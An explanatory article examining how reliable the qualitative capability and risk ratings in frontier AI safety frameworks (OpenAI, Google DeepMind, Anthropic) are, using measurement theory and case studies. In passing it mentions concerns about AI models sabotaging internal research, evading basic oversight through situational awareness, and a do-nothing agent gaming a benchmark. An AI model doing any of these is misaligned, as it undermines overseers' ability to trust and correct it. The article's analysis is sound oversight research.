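# How reliable are qualitative status ratings in frontier AI capability trackers?

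## What a status rating says and what reliability means

A status rating is a word or short phrase, chosen from an ordered set, that sums up a judgment about an AI model's capability or risk. The companies that build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, test each new one for abilities that could help someone do great harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer systems. The write-up can run to a hundred pages, but most people see only the ratings. For example, OpenAI rates a model "High" or "Critical" in cybersecurity, Google DeepMind reports that a model has met an "alert threshold", and Anthropic puts a risk at "very low". Evaluators and public trackers outside the companies add their own labels, such as "emerging".

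The practice dates from late 2023, when Anthropic and OpenAI published their first safety frameworks, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body to which both companies belong. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, covers 12 companies with such policies. Most of the policies rely on capability thresholds, which describe levels of ability at which a developer says it needs stronger safeguards. When a rating determines whether a developer applies those safeguards, it matters a good deal whether another competent person with the same evidence would have chosen the same rating. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough to produce that agreement.

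### The parts of a rating

A status rating has six parts: the thing rated, an ordered scale, the cut-offs between its levels, the evidence, the rater, and the rule for choosing a level based on the evidence. Readers can learn little beyond the scale from the published label. In September 2026, OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cybersecurity and explained the label at more length than usual, which makes it a convenient example.

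The name "Astra" does not fully identify what OpenAI rated, because a model comes with tools, settings and restrictions that can differ between versions. Some of the test results in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) come from a version with special access for cyber-defenders, which ordinary customers do not get. The rating scale has two named levels, High and Critical, and a model below High has no label.

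The cut-off for a rating is a written description. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out a novel attack on a hardened target when given only a broad goal. OpenAI does not say how many systems count as "many". Other developers' cut-offs are no more precise. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) separates two neighbouring levels for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons by whether the harm would be "significant" or "severe", but its glossary defines neither word.

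OpenAI's evidence included a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. It also had results on 20 more recent flaws, and expert-led trials in which Astra broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the machine underneath. OpenAI assigned the rating itself, and it relies on an internal Safety Advisory Group for recommendations. It combines test scores with what it calls "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Google DeepMind also admits to "some level of subjective analysis", and the commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* objects that the framework still rests on internal judgment with limited outside accountability.

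The cut-offs come mostly from threat models. A threat model describes a path by which an AI model could contribute to serious harm, including who the attacker is, what that person lacks, and which step the AI would help with. Frontier Model Forum describes analysts working back from a catastrophe to the help it would require, and forward from an ability to its possible misuse. The label therefore depends on the imagined attacker as well as on the model. For example, OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology is based on a novice with a basic technical background who wants to make a known biological or chemical threat, while one route to "Critical" is based on an expert who wants to make a highly dangerous new one.

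A rating also depends on uplift, the extra ability a model gives a person beyond what their other tools provide. Developers measure uplift against different baselines. In biology, OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind compares with a world that has no generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests a world with only the best AI models of 2023, while Microsoft, according to the Forum, counts everything currently available, including models that anyone can download. A new model that adds a great deal to the tools of 2021 but almost nothing to those available now could therefore get a high label on OpenAI's baseline and none on Microsoft's.

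Elicitation means the prompts, tools and computing effort that testers use to draw out a model's best performance, so any capability rating depends partly on how hard the testers tried. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, on the highest settings and with its best supporting software, but still treats the result as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model.

### Four labels, one model

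These labels describe different things, although newspapers and company announcements often present them as if they were on a single scale. Suppose a developer finishes a model called Heron and publishes four statements about biological weapons: Heron has reached "High", it has met the alert threshold for "Critical", the risk of severe harm from releasing it is "low", and the developer has "medium confidence" in that risk rating. All four statements can be true at the same time.

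| Label for Heron | What it describes | What could change it while Heron stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| "High" | What the model can do with its safeguards off | Better elicitation, or a different uplift baseline |
| "Alert threshold met" | How soon a model may reach the next capability threshold | Faster progress in the field, or a decision to move the mark |
| "Low" risk | How likely and how bad the harm is once safeguards are on | A new way round the safeguards, or more attackers |
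| "Medium confidence" | How well the evidence supports another rating | A new study that fits the earlier ones or contradicts them |

The alert threshold is the easiest of the four to misread. Google DeepMind sets its alert thresholds slightly below its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), the company's name for its capability thresholds for severe harm. An alert is a warning that a model may reach a CCL before the next full assessment, not a finding that it has already reached one. It therefore depends on the testing schedule and the speed of progress as well as on the model.

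OpenAI rated its Astra model Critical and, in the same announcement, judged that the model's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. The first judgment concerns what the model can do without safeguards, and the second concerns the risk that remains with refusals, monitoring and restricted access in place. A reader can dispute either judgment without disputing the other.

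Risk and confidence are harder to separate. Anthropic bases the ratings in its Risk Reports on both capabilities and protective measures. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models acting against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to a news item on Webull, Anthropic thought its existing arguments would probably still support "very low" but chose "low" because it had become less certain. Readers who see only the rating cannot tell how much of the change came from greater risk and how much from greater uncertainty.

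Anthropic argued in February that catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim. A reviewer could reach that conclusion about the argument and still guess that the risk was very low.

### Reliability, validity and calibration

Reliability is consistency. Agreement between raters is how often five raters, given the same evidence on Heron and unable to confer, choose the same rating. Repeatability is whether one rater gives that evidence the same rating in March and again in June. Stability over time is whether the whole procedure, including fresh tests, gives an unchanged model the same rating a year later.

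Validity is whether the label measures what it is supposed to measure. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) draws the line between agreement under the same conditions and agreement with the intended target. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) puts it in terms of error: random errors damage reliability, systematic ones damage validity. A little notation helps. Number the steps of the scale, and let *T* be the model's true step, *B* an error that every rater shares and *E* the error peculiar to one rater. The rating *X* is then

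*X* = *T* + *B* + *E*

(This treats the steps as evenly spaced, though on verbal scales they rarely are.) Agreement between raters depends only on how much *E* varies, so it carries no information about *B*.

Suppose five careful raters assess ten models, each of which could give a novice real help with a biological weapon. They all test the public versions, which refuse dangerous questions, and conclude that every model falls short of "High". The fifty ratings agree perfectly, but they are all wrong. The panel would make the same mistakes if it repeated the assessment next month, and so would a sixth rater with the same training.

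Caban (2026) writes in *Measurement Without Validity*, "Agreement on a distorted signal is agreement on distortion." Caban cites a real airline-booking test for AI agents in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the tasks. Two scorers applying the test's pass mark could have agreed on every one of those passes. According to *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026), agreement between indicators supports validity only if someone can explain why the indicators track the property in question.

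Ratings can also fail in the opposite way, by being right on average but inconsistent between raters. Suppose six raters assess a model whose true level is High, on a scale of low, medium, High and Critical. Two rate it medium, two High and two Critical. Their average is exactly right, so *B* is zero. But a developer publishes only one label, and a single rating drawn at random from this panel has a two-in-three chance of being wrong. The difference between labels is large under OpenAI's rules, because a Critical rating halts development until the company has specified adequate safeguards.

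More raters would help this panel. Its single ratings have a spread of about 0.82 of a step, and the average of *n* independent raters has a spread of 0.82/√*n*, or about a third of a step for six raters. The unanimous panel needs a different test instead, because averaging more ratings does not change *B*.

Validity also depends on what people do with a rating. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes the standard view in psychology that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test alone. A chain of inferences runs from a performance to a score, from the score to similar tasks, from those tasks to the real world, and from there to a decision. The second inference could have failed for Astra's ExploitBench result. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, a problem called contamination,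 so the company built the set of 20 newer flaws.

Weaknesses at different stages of an evaluation compound. In Caban's worked example, an evaluation loses 30% of its validity in task writing, 20% in the simulated setting and 25% in scoring, which leaves 42% (0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75). Caban offers this as a rough bound that assumes the losses are independent, and nobody has measured such figures for a developer's status rating. The example is still a good reason to check more than the last stage.

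Calibration applies to statements of confidence. A rater who is "80 per cent sure" on a hundred occasions is well calibrated if about eighty of those judgments turn out right, so a single label cannot show whether a rater is calibrated. A well-calibrated rater can still be uninformative. If three models in ten reach a threshold, a rater who answers "30 per cent" for every model is perfectly calibrated but does not distinguish the models that reach it from those that do not. Nobody can score Heron's "medium confidence" for calibration until the developer publishes a probability range for the phrase, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does for its likelihood words.

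### Why capability stands in for risk

The public presumably wants to know the risk, but developers mostly rate capability. They have a decent reason, since risk is hard to estimate for frontier AI. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk threshold as a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, an AI system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. US aviation has limits of this type, such as the rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Aviation regulators have accident data and well-understood ways for a plane to fail. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) notes that frontier AI has no such history.

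Computing power, at the other extreme, is easy to count. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, because a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. Capability falls between risk and compute, since it is more closely tied to harm than compute is and easier to test than risk.

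A "High" rating may be a valid measure of a model's capability but a poor measure of its risk, because harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society defends itself. Koessler and colleagues add that developers who set capability thresholds without estimating risk may set them at different levels of risk in different fields. If so, "High" in biology and "High" in cybersecurity would not mean equal danger. They recommend deciding how much risk is acceptable first, then tracing the paths to harm and placing the capability threshold where the risk would exceed that limit. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that it had not explicitly tied its thresholds to a stated tolerance for such harm.

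### When a label triggers something

OpenAI also used "low" and "medium" ratings until April 2025, when it dropped them because, it said, they "were not operationally involved" in the work. Moving a model from one to the other triggered no action. Such a label only informs readers, and a wrong one misleads them until someone corrects it.

High and Critical ratings have practical consequences. On 7 August 2026, weeks before it settled on the Critical rating, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level, a conclusion it had come to the night before. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company then tightened security, monitored everything the model did as an agent, and paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. The extra work on safeguards delayed parts of the model's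 development and release. The labels now also have some legal weight, because OpenAI (2026) has included relevant parts of its framework in a document that addresses California and EU requirements.

When a rating has consequences, setting it too low can put a dangerous model in public hands without adequate protection, and setting it too high holds up useful work. The rater also gains a stake in the result. Koessler and colleagues argue that fixing a risk threshold in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable, but also gives the company a reason to produce a low estimate. The same incentive applies when a developer rates its own model's capabilities. Caban therefore proposes a stricter standard of agreement for scoring that determines whether a model can be deployed (0.80) than for exploratory tests (0.67), where 1 is perfect agreement.

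## How AI developers decide that a threshold is reached

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic decide on a rating in broadly the same way. Analysts describe a path to serious harm and derive a threshold from it, testers evaluate the model, specialists weigh the results, and someone with authority decides. None of the three frameworks has a formula for converting test results into a rating, so the outcome depends on who makes each judgment and how the company has worded the question.

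### OpenAI: a committee recommends, the chief executive decides

OpenAI first chooses which abilities to rate, tracking only those that meet five criteria in its Preparedness Framework. There must be a plausible route from the ability to harm, and testers must be able to measure the ability. The harm must be severe, new (nobody could have caused it in the same way with the tools of 2021), and either immediate or impossible to remedy. Three fields currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (AI that speeds up AI research). Nuclear weapons do not, partly because nobody can fully study their development outside a classified setting. The lack of a nuclear rating is therefore not evidence that an OpenAI model is safe in that field.

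Each field has up to two thresholds, High and Critical, and a threat model that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves. Broadly, a model reaches High if it makes existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical if it opens a new kind of route "with no ready precedent".

OpenAI uses two kinds of tests. Its automated tests, called scalable evaluations, each have an "indicative threshold", a score set in advance at which the model may have reached High or Critical capability. These tests measure proxies for dangerous capabilities. In biology, for example, they cover five stages of making a weapon, from the first idea to release, and include questions about fixing problems in the laboratory. "Deep dives" are slower and more expensive, and include attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous behaviour, studies in real laboratories and assessments by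 outside evaluators.

Staff compile the automated results, with any caveats, into a Capabilities Report for the Safety Advisory Group. The group can then decide whether the model has crossed the threshold or ask for a deep dive.

If a model's automated test scores stay below their indicative thresholds, the group may conclude that the model is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. High scores are less conclusive. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's companion document for California and EU rules, explains that some tests can help rule a threshold out, but that a model can pass them without having reached it. This is sensible for a proxy. A model that cannot answer questions about failed cell cultures probably cannot guide a novice through the work, but one that answers them all might still fail to get the novice through it. However, this approach relies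 heavily on low scores being accurate, because if testers fail to draw out what a model can do, the process may end before anyone investigates further.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group assesses capability levels and makes recommendations, but the company's leadership makes the final decisions. OpenAI defines leadership here as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. The leadership appoints the group's members, who serve one-year terms, and its chair, who makes the final decision within the group. The leadership can also act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision, but the advisory group cannot overrule the leadership.

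### Google DeepMind: alert thresholds and an unnamed decision-maker

Google DeepMind derives its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) by identifying the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and working out the minimum abilities a model would need to complete one. Its CCLs cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and machine-learning research. It also sets Tracked Capability Levels below some CCLs, for harm that is significant but not severe. One covers weapons and another covers "stealth and situational awareness", a model's ability to work out the circumstances in which it is running and get around basic oversight.

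Developers use judgment before the main tests begin, when they decide whether to run them. A new frontier model must have a full assessment before its first release outside the company, except for some small, low-risk releases to trusted testers. A later version needs another only if it has meaningful new abilities and the company believes these could undermine its case that the risk is acceptable. Staff look at the new version's size, origins and scores on general benchmarks, and may run lighter versions of the dangerous-capability tests. If they see no material change, they don't repeat the full assessment.

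The full assessment centres on "early warning evaluations", which test the specific scenarios in the threat models. The company can set an alert threshold using test scores, expert opinion or other information, so an alert need not correspond to a specific score. When a model reaches an alert threshold, internal experts, joined by external ones as needed, assess how close it is to the CCL and then draw up a response plan. The plan usually focuses on safeguards, but if the experts consider the risk acceptable and the model still far from the CCL, they may move the alert threshold instead.

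Google DeepMind expects its assessments to involve subjective analysis "often", because the science of AI risk assessment is still developing. Its framework gives little detail about who will do that analysis. An "appropriate governance function" must accept the remaining risk before a model's release. The governance section mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures, but names no committee or officer. The framework also names no role responsible for the earlier finding that a model has reached a CCL. OpenAI, by contrast, has made public who decides.

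One of Google DeepMind's thresholds for AI research also depends on events rather than tests. A model reaches "ML R&D acceleration level 1" if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" and progress has substantially sped up as a result. No test done before the model is used internally could establish that. Google DeepMind may rely on its own experience of faster research as evidence, because it does not expect outsiders to put significantly more effort into such work than it does. This reasoning is fair, but outsiders could not repeat the measurement.

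### Anthropic: experts write an argument

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one for known types and one for new types. The others concern misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings and AI that can automate research in important fields. Anthropic does not specify the tests that will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and says it cannot yet do so in much detail.

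Anthropic's own specialists write a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat, they describe the evidence about the models' abilities, the safeguards and the remaining risk. As part of this argument, they discuss whether Anthropic believes it has crossed the relevant threshold. Colleagues check the report for weak methods and missing evidence, and the company usually seeks comments from outside experts too.

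The draft and the comments then go to Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who implements the policy. They make "the ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps govern the company. The board and the trust must explicitly approve going ahead only when the case for it relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to risks that other companies' models already create. The Responsible Scaling Officer also makes judgment calls on what the policy means, so the same person helps to interpret a threshold and then to decide whether the company has applied it properly.

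Anthropic publishes a separate analysis, without waiting for the next Risk Report, when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed. For a model used only internally, it has 30 days to publish the analysis after deciding that the model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. Both requirements depend on the company's own comparison of the new model with earlier ones.

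### Terms that leave room for judgment

The people in these roles have to apply wording like the following.

| Threshold | Published wording | What the rater must settle |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, High | Automates operations against "reasonably hardened targets" | How good the target's defences must be |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity, Critical | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in "many hardened" critical systems | How many systems, and which ones count as hardened |
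| OpenAI, biology, High | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices | How much extra help is meaningful |
| Google DeepMind, cyber CCL | "Sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" | How much help is sufficient, and for which attacks |
| Google DeepMind, weapons CCL | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" | How likely the harm is, and where "severe" begins |
| Anthropic, known weapons | Can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | How much help is significant |
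| Anthropic, new weapons | Can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" | Whether the model really replaces a leading specialist |

OpenAI could easily narrow some of these gaps by replacing "many" with a number and publishing a list of defences that make a system "hardened". Two raters would then be counting the same thing, though they might still disagree about whether a particular attack worked.

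"Expected harm" is harder to pin down because it depends on attackers' behaviour as well as the model's ability, so a rater has to forecast how many groups will attempt an attack. Suppose 20 groups a year attempt an attack that would cause $50 billion in damage, and a model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 2%. The extra expected harm is 20 × 0.01 × $50 billion, or $10 billion a year. A second rater who accepts the same test results but expects only five groups to try gets $2.5 billion. Google DeepMind gives no figure for "severe scale", so it is unclear whether either estimate would be enough.

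Numbers make part of Anthropic's threshold for automated research more precise. The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress has doubled in speed, or the company expects it to, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause, so that the trend would probably lead to still faster progress. Anthropic defines a doubled rate as two years' worth of baseline progress in one year. For example, if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold in a year (3-fold from more hardware times 3-fold from better algorithms), it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate.

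Anthropic's definition is unusually exact, but a rater must still estimate what would have happened without AI. Suppose effective computing power keeps growing ninefold a year, and the company estimates that without AI tools it would now grow only threefold. AI has then doubled the rate of progress, because two threefold increases in a year make a ninefold increase. The threshold is still not met, because growth is no faster than before, and Anthropic also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest extended rate it saw before AI contributed much to the work. The company clarified this point in July 2026 and admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

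### Claude Opus 4.6 and the AI research threshold

Anthropic had already met this difficulty with an earlier threshold, AI R&D-4, which was the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research work. In February 2026, under version 2.2 of its policy, it had to decide whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed that threshold. The main worry behind the threshold was that a model doing research inside the company might sabotage the work without human direction, rather than that someone would steal the model.

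Since October 2024, Anthropic had required an affirmative case that a model was "sufficiently far" from a threshold, rather than a pass on tests chosen in advance. Its staff therefore had to give good reasons for thinking that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher, even if nobody had proved that it could.

The threshold's wording made this hard to judge. Suppose a model can write the code, run the experiments and draft the results, but sometimes follows a mistaken idea for days unless a senior colleague steps in. One rater says it has not "fully" automated the entry-level job. Another points out that junior researchers need this help too. They agree about what the model did but disagree about what an entry-level job involves. Another benchmark would not settle this, but a written description of the job and the supervision allowed might.

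On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had determined that Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The announcement left the supporting evidence to the model's system card, the long safety document that accompanies a release, and gave no probability that the conclusion was wrong.

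Crossing AI R&D-4 would have required Anthropic to identify the most pressing risks from a model pursuing its own goals and explain how it had reduced them. Anthropic had already made a similar commitment when it released the previous model, Claude Opus 4.5, promising a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on the same day as the determination, explaining that it did not want to rely solely on subjective assessments.

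This was a sensible way to handle a doubtful rating, because if the "not crossed" finding was wrong, the company had still examined much of the danger it would have had to examine after a "crossed" finding. But the rating had become much less useful as a measurement. Anthropic had described the same difficulty with Opus 4.5. Both models received the same rating, so the ratings alone showed no change, even though the company found them harder to justify as capabilities grew. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0.

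### Current ratings, and why they do not convert

The table lists ratings and thresholds for recent models as of November 2026. Entries that begin with "tests" or "thresholds" give the scale that applies to the model, not a result.

| Model | Biological and chemical weapons | Cybersecurity | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.6 (July) | Treated as High | Treated as High | Below High |
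| OpenAI GPT-6 Astra (September) | Thresholds: High, Critical | Critical | Thresholds: High, Critical |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 (November) | Tests for High and Critical | Tests for Critical | Tests for High |
| Google DeepMind Gemini 4 | Thresholds: tracked level, CCL | Threshold: CCL | Thresholds: tracked level for stealth, two CCLs |
| Anthropic Claude Mythos 5.2 (November) | Below the threshold for new weapons | No threshold in the policy | Threshold: automated research |

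Even the entries for a single company need careful reading. In the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI writes that it is "treating" three models as High in biology and cybersecurity, and that none of them "reach" High in self-improvement. A company can treat a model as High as a precaution, so "treating" does not imply that the model reached the threshold. OpenAI (2026) used the firmer wording for GPT-6 Astra, calling it the company's first model "to reach the Critical level" in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has sections on tests for both High and Critical in biology, but its only such section for cybersecurity covers tests that "inform the assessment" of Critical. That is consistent with the scores being evidence for a judgment rather than the judgment itself.

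The Mythos entry comes from Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), which covers Anthropic's finding that the model had not crossed the company's higher biology threshold. That threshold differs from OpenAI's Critical threshold, so the finding does not establish that the model is below Critical. Anthropic's threshold concerns a well-resourced team that could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist to design and deploy a weapon with consequences at least as bad as those of COVID-19. A model can reach Critical on OpenAI's scale with no specialist or new weapon involved, if it can carry out the full production of a regulated biological agent with laboratory equipment and no human intervention.

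OpenAI's and Anthropic's lower biology thresholds also differ. OpenAI asks whether a model could help a novice create a known threat. Anthropic asks whether a model could help people with basic training both create and deploy a weapon with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model that helped novices make a known toxin but not spread it could therefore be rated High by OpenAI without reaching Anthropic's threshold. The two companies cannot be compared on cybersecurity because Anthropic's policy has no threshold for it.

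It might still seem possible to draw up a rough conversion table, as people do for school grades from different countries. A conversion of that kind needs the scales to put models in the same order, at least most of the time. The AI research thresholds show how they can fail to. Imagine two models:

- Model P can replace every AI researcher at a company, but at four times the cost, so nobody uses it much and progress does not speed up.
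- Model Q cannot replace the researchers, but it makes them so productive that AI progress runs 60% faster than before.

P crosses Anthropic's threshold, which allows costs up to five times as high. It does not reach Google DeepMind's automation CCL, which requires "approximately comparable" costs, or its acceleration CCL, because progress has not accelerated. Q falls short of Anthropic's threshold because progress has not doubled, but Google DeepMind could reasonably decide that a 60% increase is "substantially accelerating" and that Q has reached a CCL. Google DeepMind's scale would then rank P and Q in the opposite order from Anthropic's, and no table for converting ratings between the two scales could preserve both orders.

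OpenAI's scale would sort these models differently again. P would probably rate at least High in self-improvement, a level that requires the equivalent of a strong mid-career engineering assistant for every researcher. One route to Critical is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", and another is progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months. Q falls far short of the second.

The OpenAI governance framework has a parallel scale with three numbered tiers. In biology and cybersecurity, its descriptions of Tiers 2 and 3 closely follow those of High and Critical in the Preparedness Framework. But the governance framework counts a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, a small fraction of what the Preparedness Framework means by severe harm. A rater who infers the meaning of "meaningful assistance" from the harm could therefore apply different thresholds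 to the same words in the two documents.

### The case for judgment

Developers have good reasons not to let a fixed score decide. Anthropic dropped prespecified tests in 2024, arguing that they can miss new risks or be triggered well before a model is dangerous. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that it had become impractical for the board to approve each one in advance. OpenAI wants to be able to consider how robust a test's method was. A rater bound to a fixed cut-off would have to accept a high score from a model known to have seen the answers in training, and a low score from testers known to have made a basic mistake.

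When Anthropic reviewed its first year under its original policy, it found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Scores from those tests would have been too low for any cut-off to work as intended. The company had also replaced the autonomy tasks named in its policy with ones it considered better, without changing the policy, and then had to consider whether this had broken the rules.

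But the same review also shows that fixed rules make lapses easier to identify. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. In one field, the tests had not been designed to show, as the policy required, that a model was at least a sixfold increase in scale away from danger. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses had created more than minimal risk, but it could identify them because the policy contained a deadline and a numerical margin. When it rewrote the policy, it extended the deadline to six months and replaced the sixfold margin with a general requirement to estimate how further progress would affect the results. To show a breach of the new requirement, an outsider would first have to argue about what counts as an adequate estimate.

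Critics make a similar complaint about OpenAI. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the 2025 version "clearly better" than its predecessor but "underspecified". It objects, among other things, that the sections on safeguards generally don't say how sure the company must be that the safeguards work, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The ratings have the same gap because they depend on "holistic judgment". OpenAI could cite its judgment whether it rated a model High after weak test results or below High after strong ones, so no combination of published scores would prove that it had departed from its framework.

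OpenAI could make its judgments easier to check by publishing each indicative threshold in advance and explaining every final rating that contradicts them. It already sets these thresholds before it sees the results, although the framework does not list them. The Safety Advisory Group could still overrule a bad test, and readers could see how often it did so and in which direction. Much of the material for this exists, since OpenAI promises to document the group's decisions and reasoning and lets employees request a summary of the results and recommendation.

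Anthropic concedes that its reliance on arguments is a problem because developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. It favours having third parties decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough. Under its own policy, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make that decision for now.

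## What "cannot rule out" tells the reader

When the evidence about a model is inconclusive, the developer still has to choose a rating. Developers often announce that they "cannot rule out" that the model has reached a threshold, and then apply the safeguards that the threshold requires. This designation describes the evidence more than the model. Three other phrases in such announcements look similar but mean something different.

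| Phrase | What the developer asserts | Do the threshold's safeguards apply? |
|---|---|---|
| "Reached" or "meets" | The model has the ability | Yes |
| "Cannot rule out" | The evidence does not show that the model lacks the ability | Usually, as a precaution |
| "Treated as" reached | Only that the safeguards apply | Yes |
| "Not reached" | The model falls short of the ability | No |

A developer that treats a model as having reached a threshold usually does so because it cannot rule the threshold out. It could have other reasons, though, such as wanting to try out new safeguards before it needs them. In a discussion of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader was "slightly confused" about how Anthropic told a model that had reached ASL-3 from one it was treating as if it had. (ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3,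 was Anthropic's name for a set of stronger safeguards, and people also used it for the threshold that required them.)

### A reversed burden of proof

With "cannot rule out", a model gets the label unless someone can show that it does not fit. This reverses the usual burden of proof, which falls on whoever wants to attach the label. Anthropic, for example, had to apply the stronger safeguards unless it could make an affirmative case that a model was far enough below a threshold.

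The burden of proof matters most when testers know little. Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from earlier, loses its biology testers a month before release and has almost no results. Heron gets no label under the ordinary burden, because nobody has shown that it is dangerous, but it gets one under the reversed burden, because nobody has shown that it is safe. A model can therefore get the label because it is capable or because it was poorly tested, and better tests could remove the label without any change to the model.

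In its system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic distinguishes "rule-out" tests, which are meant to show that a model falls below a threshold, from "rule-in" tests, which are meant to show that it has crossed one. Rule-in tests are much harder to run and typically involve a trial with human participants. Most of Anthropic's tests at the time were rule-out tests. A developer that relies mostly on rule-out tests can often say "not reached" or "cannot rule out", but seldom "reached".

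### How likely is likely enough?

Nobody can rule anything out with certainty, so a developer that says "cannot rule out" about some models and not others must have a cut-off in mind, a probability below which it will say "not reached". Standard decision theory shows where that cut-off should be.

The developer can make two mistakes. A false alarm is labelling a model that has not reached the threshold, and a miss is failing to label one that has. Let *p* be the probability that the model has reached the threshold, and assume that correct decisions cost nothing. Labelling the model has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm), and not labelling it has an expected cost of *p* × C(miss). Labelling is the cheaper choice when

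*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, test similar models and both estimate a 10% probability that their model has reached the threshold. Alder considers a miss 19 times as bad as a false alarm, so its cut-off is 1/(1 + 19), or 5%. Birch considers a miss 4 times as bad, so its cut-off is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Alder announces that it cannot rule out that its model has reached the threshold, while Birch announces that its model has not reached it. The developers agree about the evidence and differ only in how bad they consider a miss, but a journalist might well conclude that Alder's model is more dangerous.

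The labels can put models in the wrong order. If Alder's next model has a 6% chance of having reached the threshold and Birch's has an 18% chance, only Alder's gets the warning.

False alarms impose a real burden. OpenAI warned that its safeguards for Astra could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity and tasks with no obvious connection to security. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 filters to add moderate computing costs and sometimes to interfere with legitimate questions. But the burden shrinks once a company has built the safeguards, and this lowers the cut-off. If it halved for Alder, a miss would be 38 times as bad as a false alarm, and the cut-off would fall from 5% to about 2.6%. Alder might then apply the label to a model that it would have called "not reached" a year earlier.

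### Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic had "not determined" whether the model required the safeguards, but "could not rule out the need" for them. The threshold for requiring them resembled Anthropic's current one for known weapons, but also covered radiological and nuclear weapons.

The clearest numbers come from a trial in which groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had only basic internet resources, while other groups also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The average score was 25% for the control group, 42% with Claude Sonnet 4, and 63% with the more capable Claude Opus 4. Anthropic calculated an uplift of 1.70 times for Sonnet 4 and 2.53 times for Opus 4. Its analysts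 considered the risk acceptable if the uplift was 2.8 times or less, and significantly higher if it was 5 times or more.

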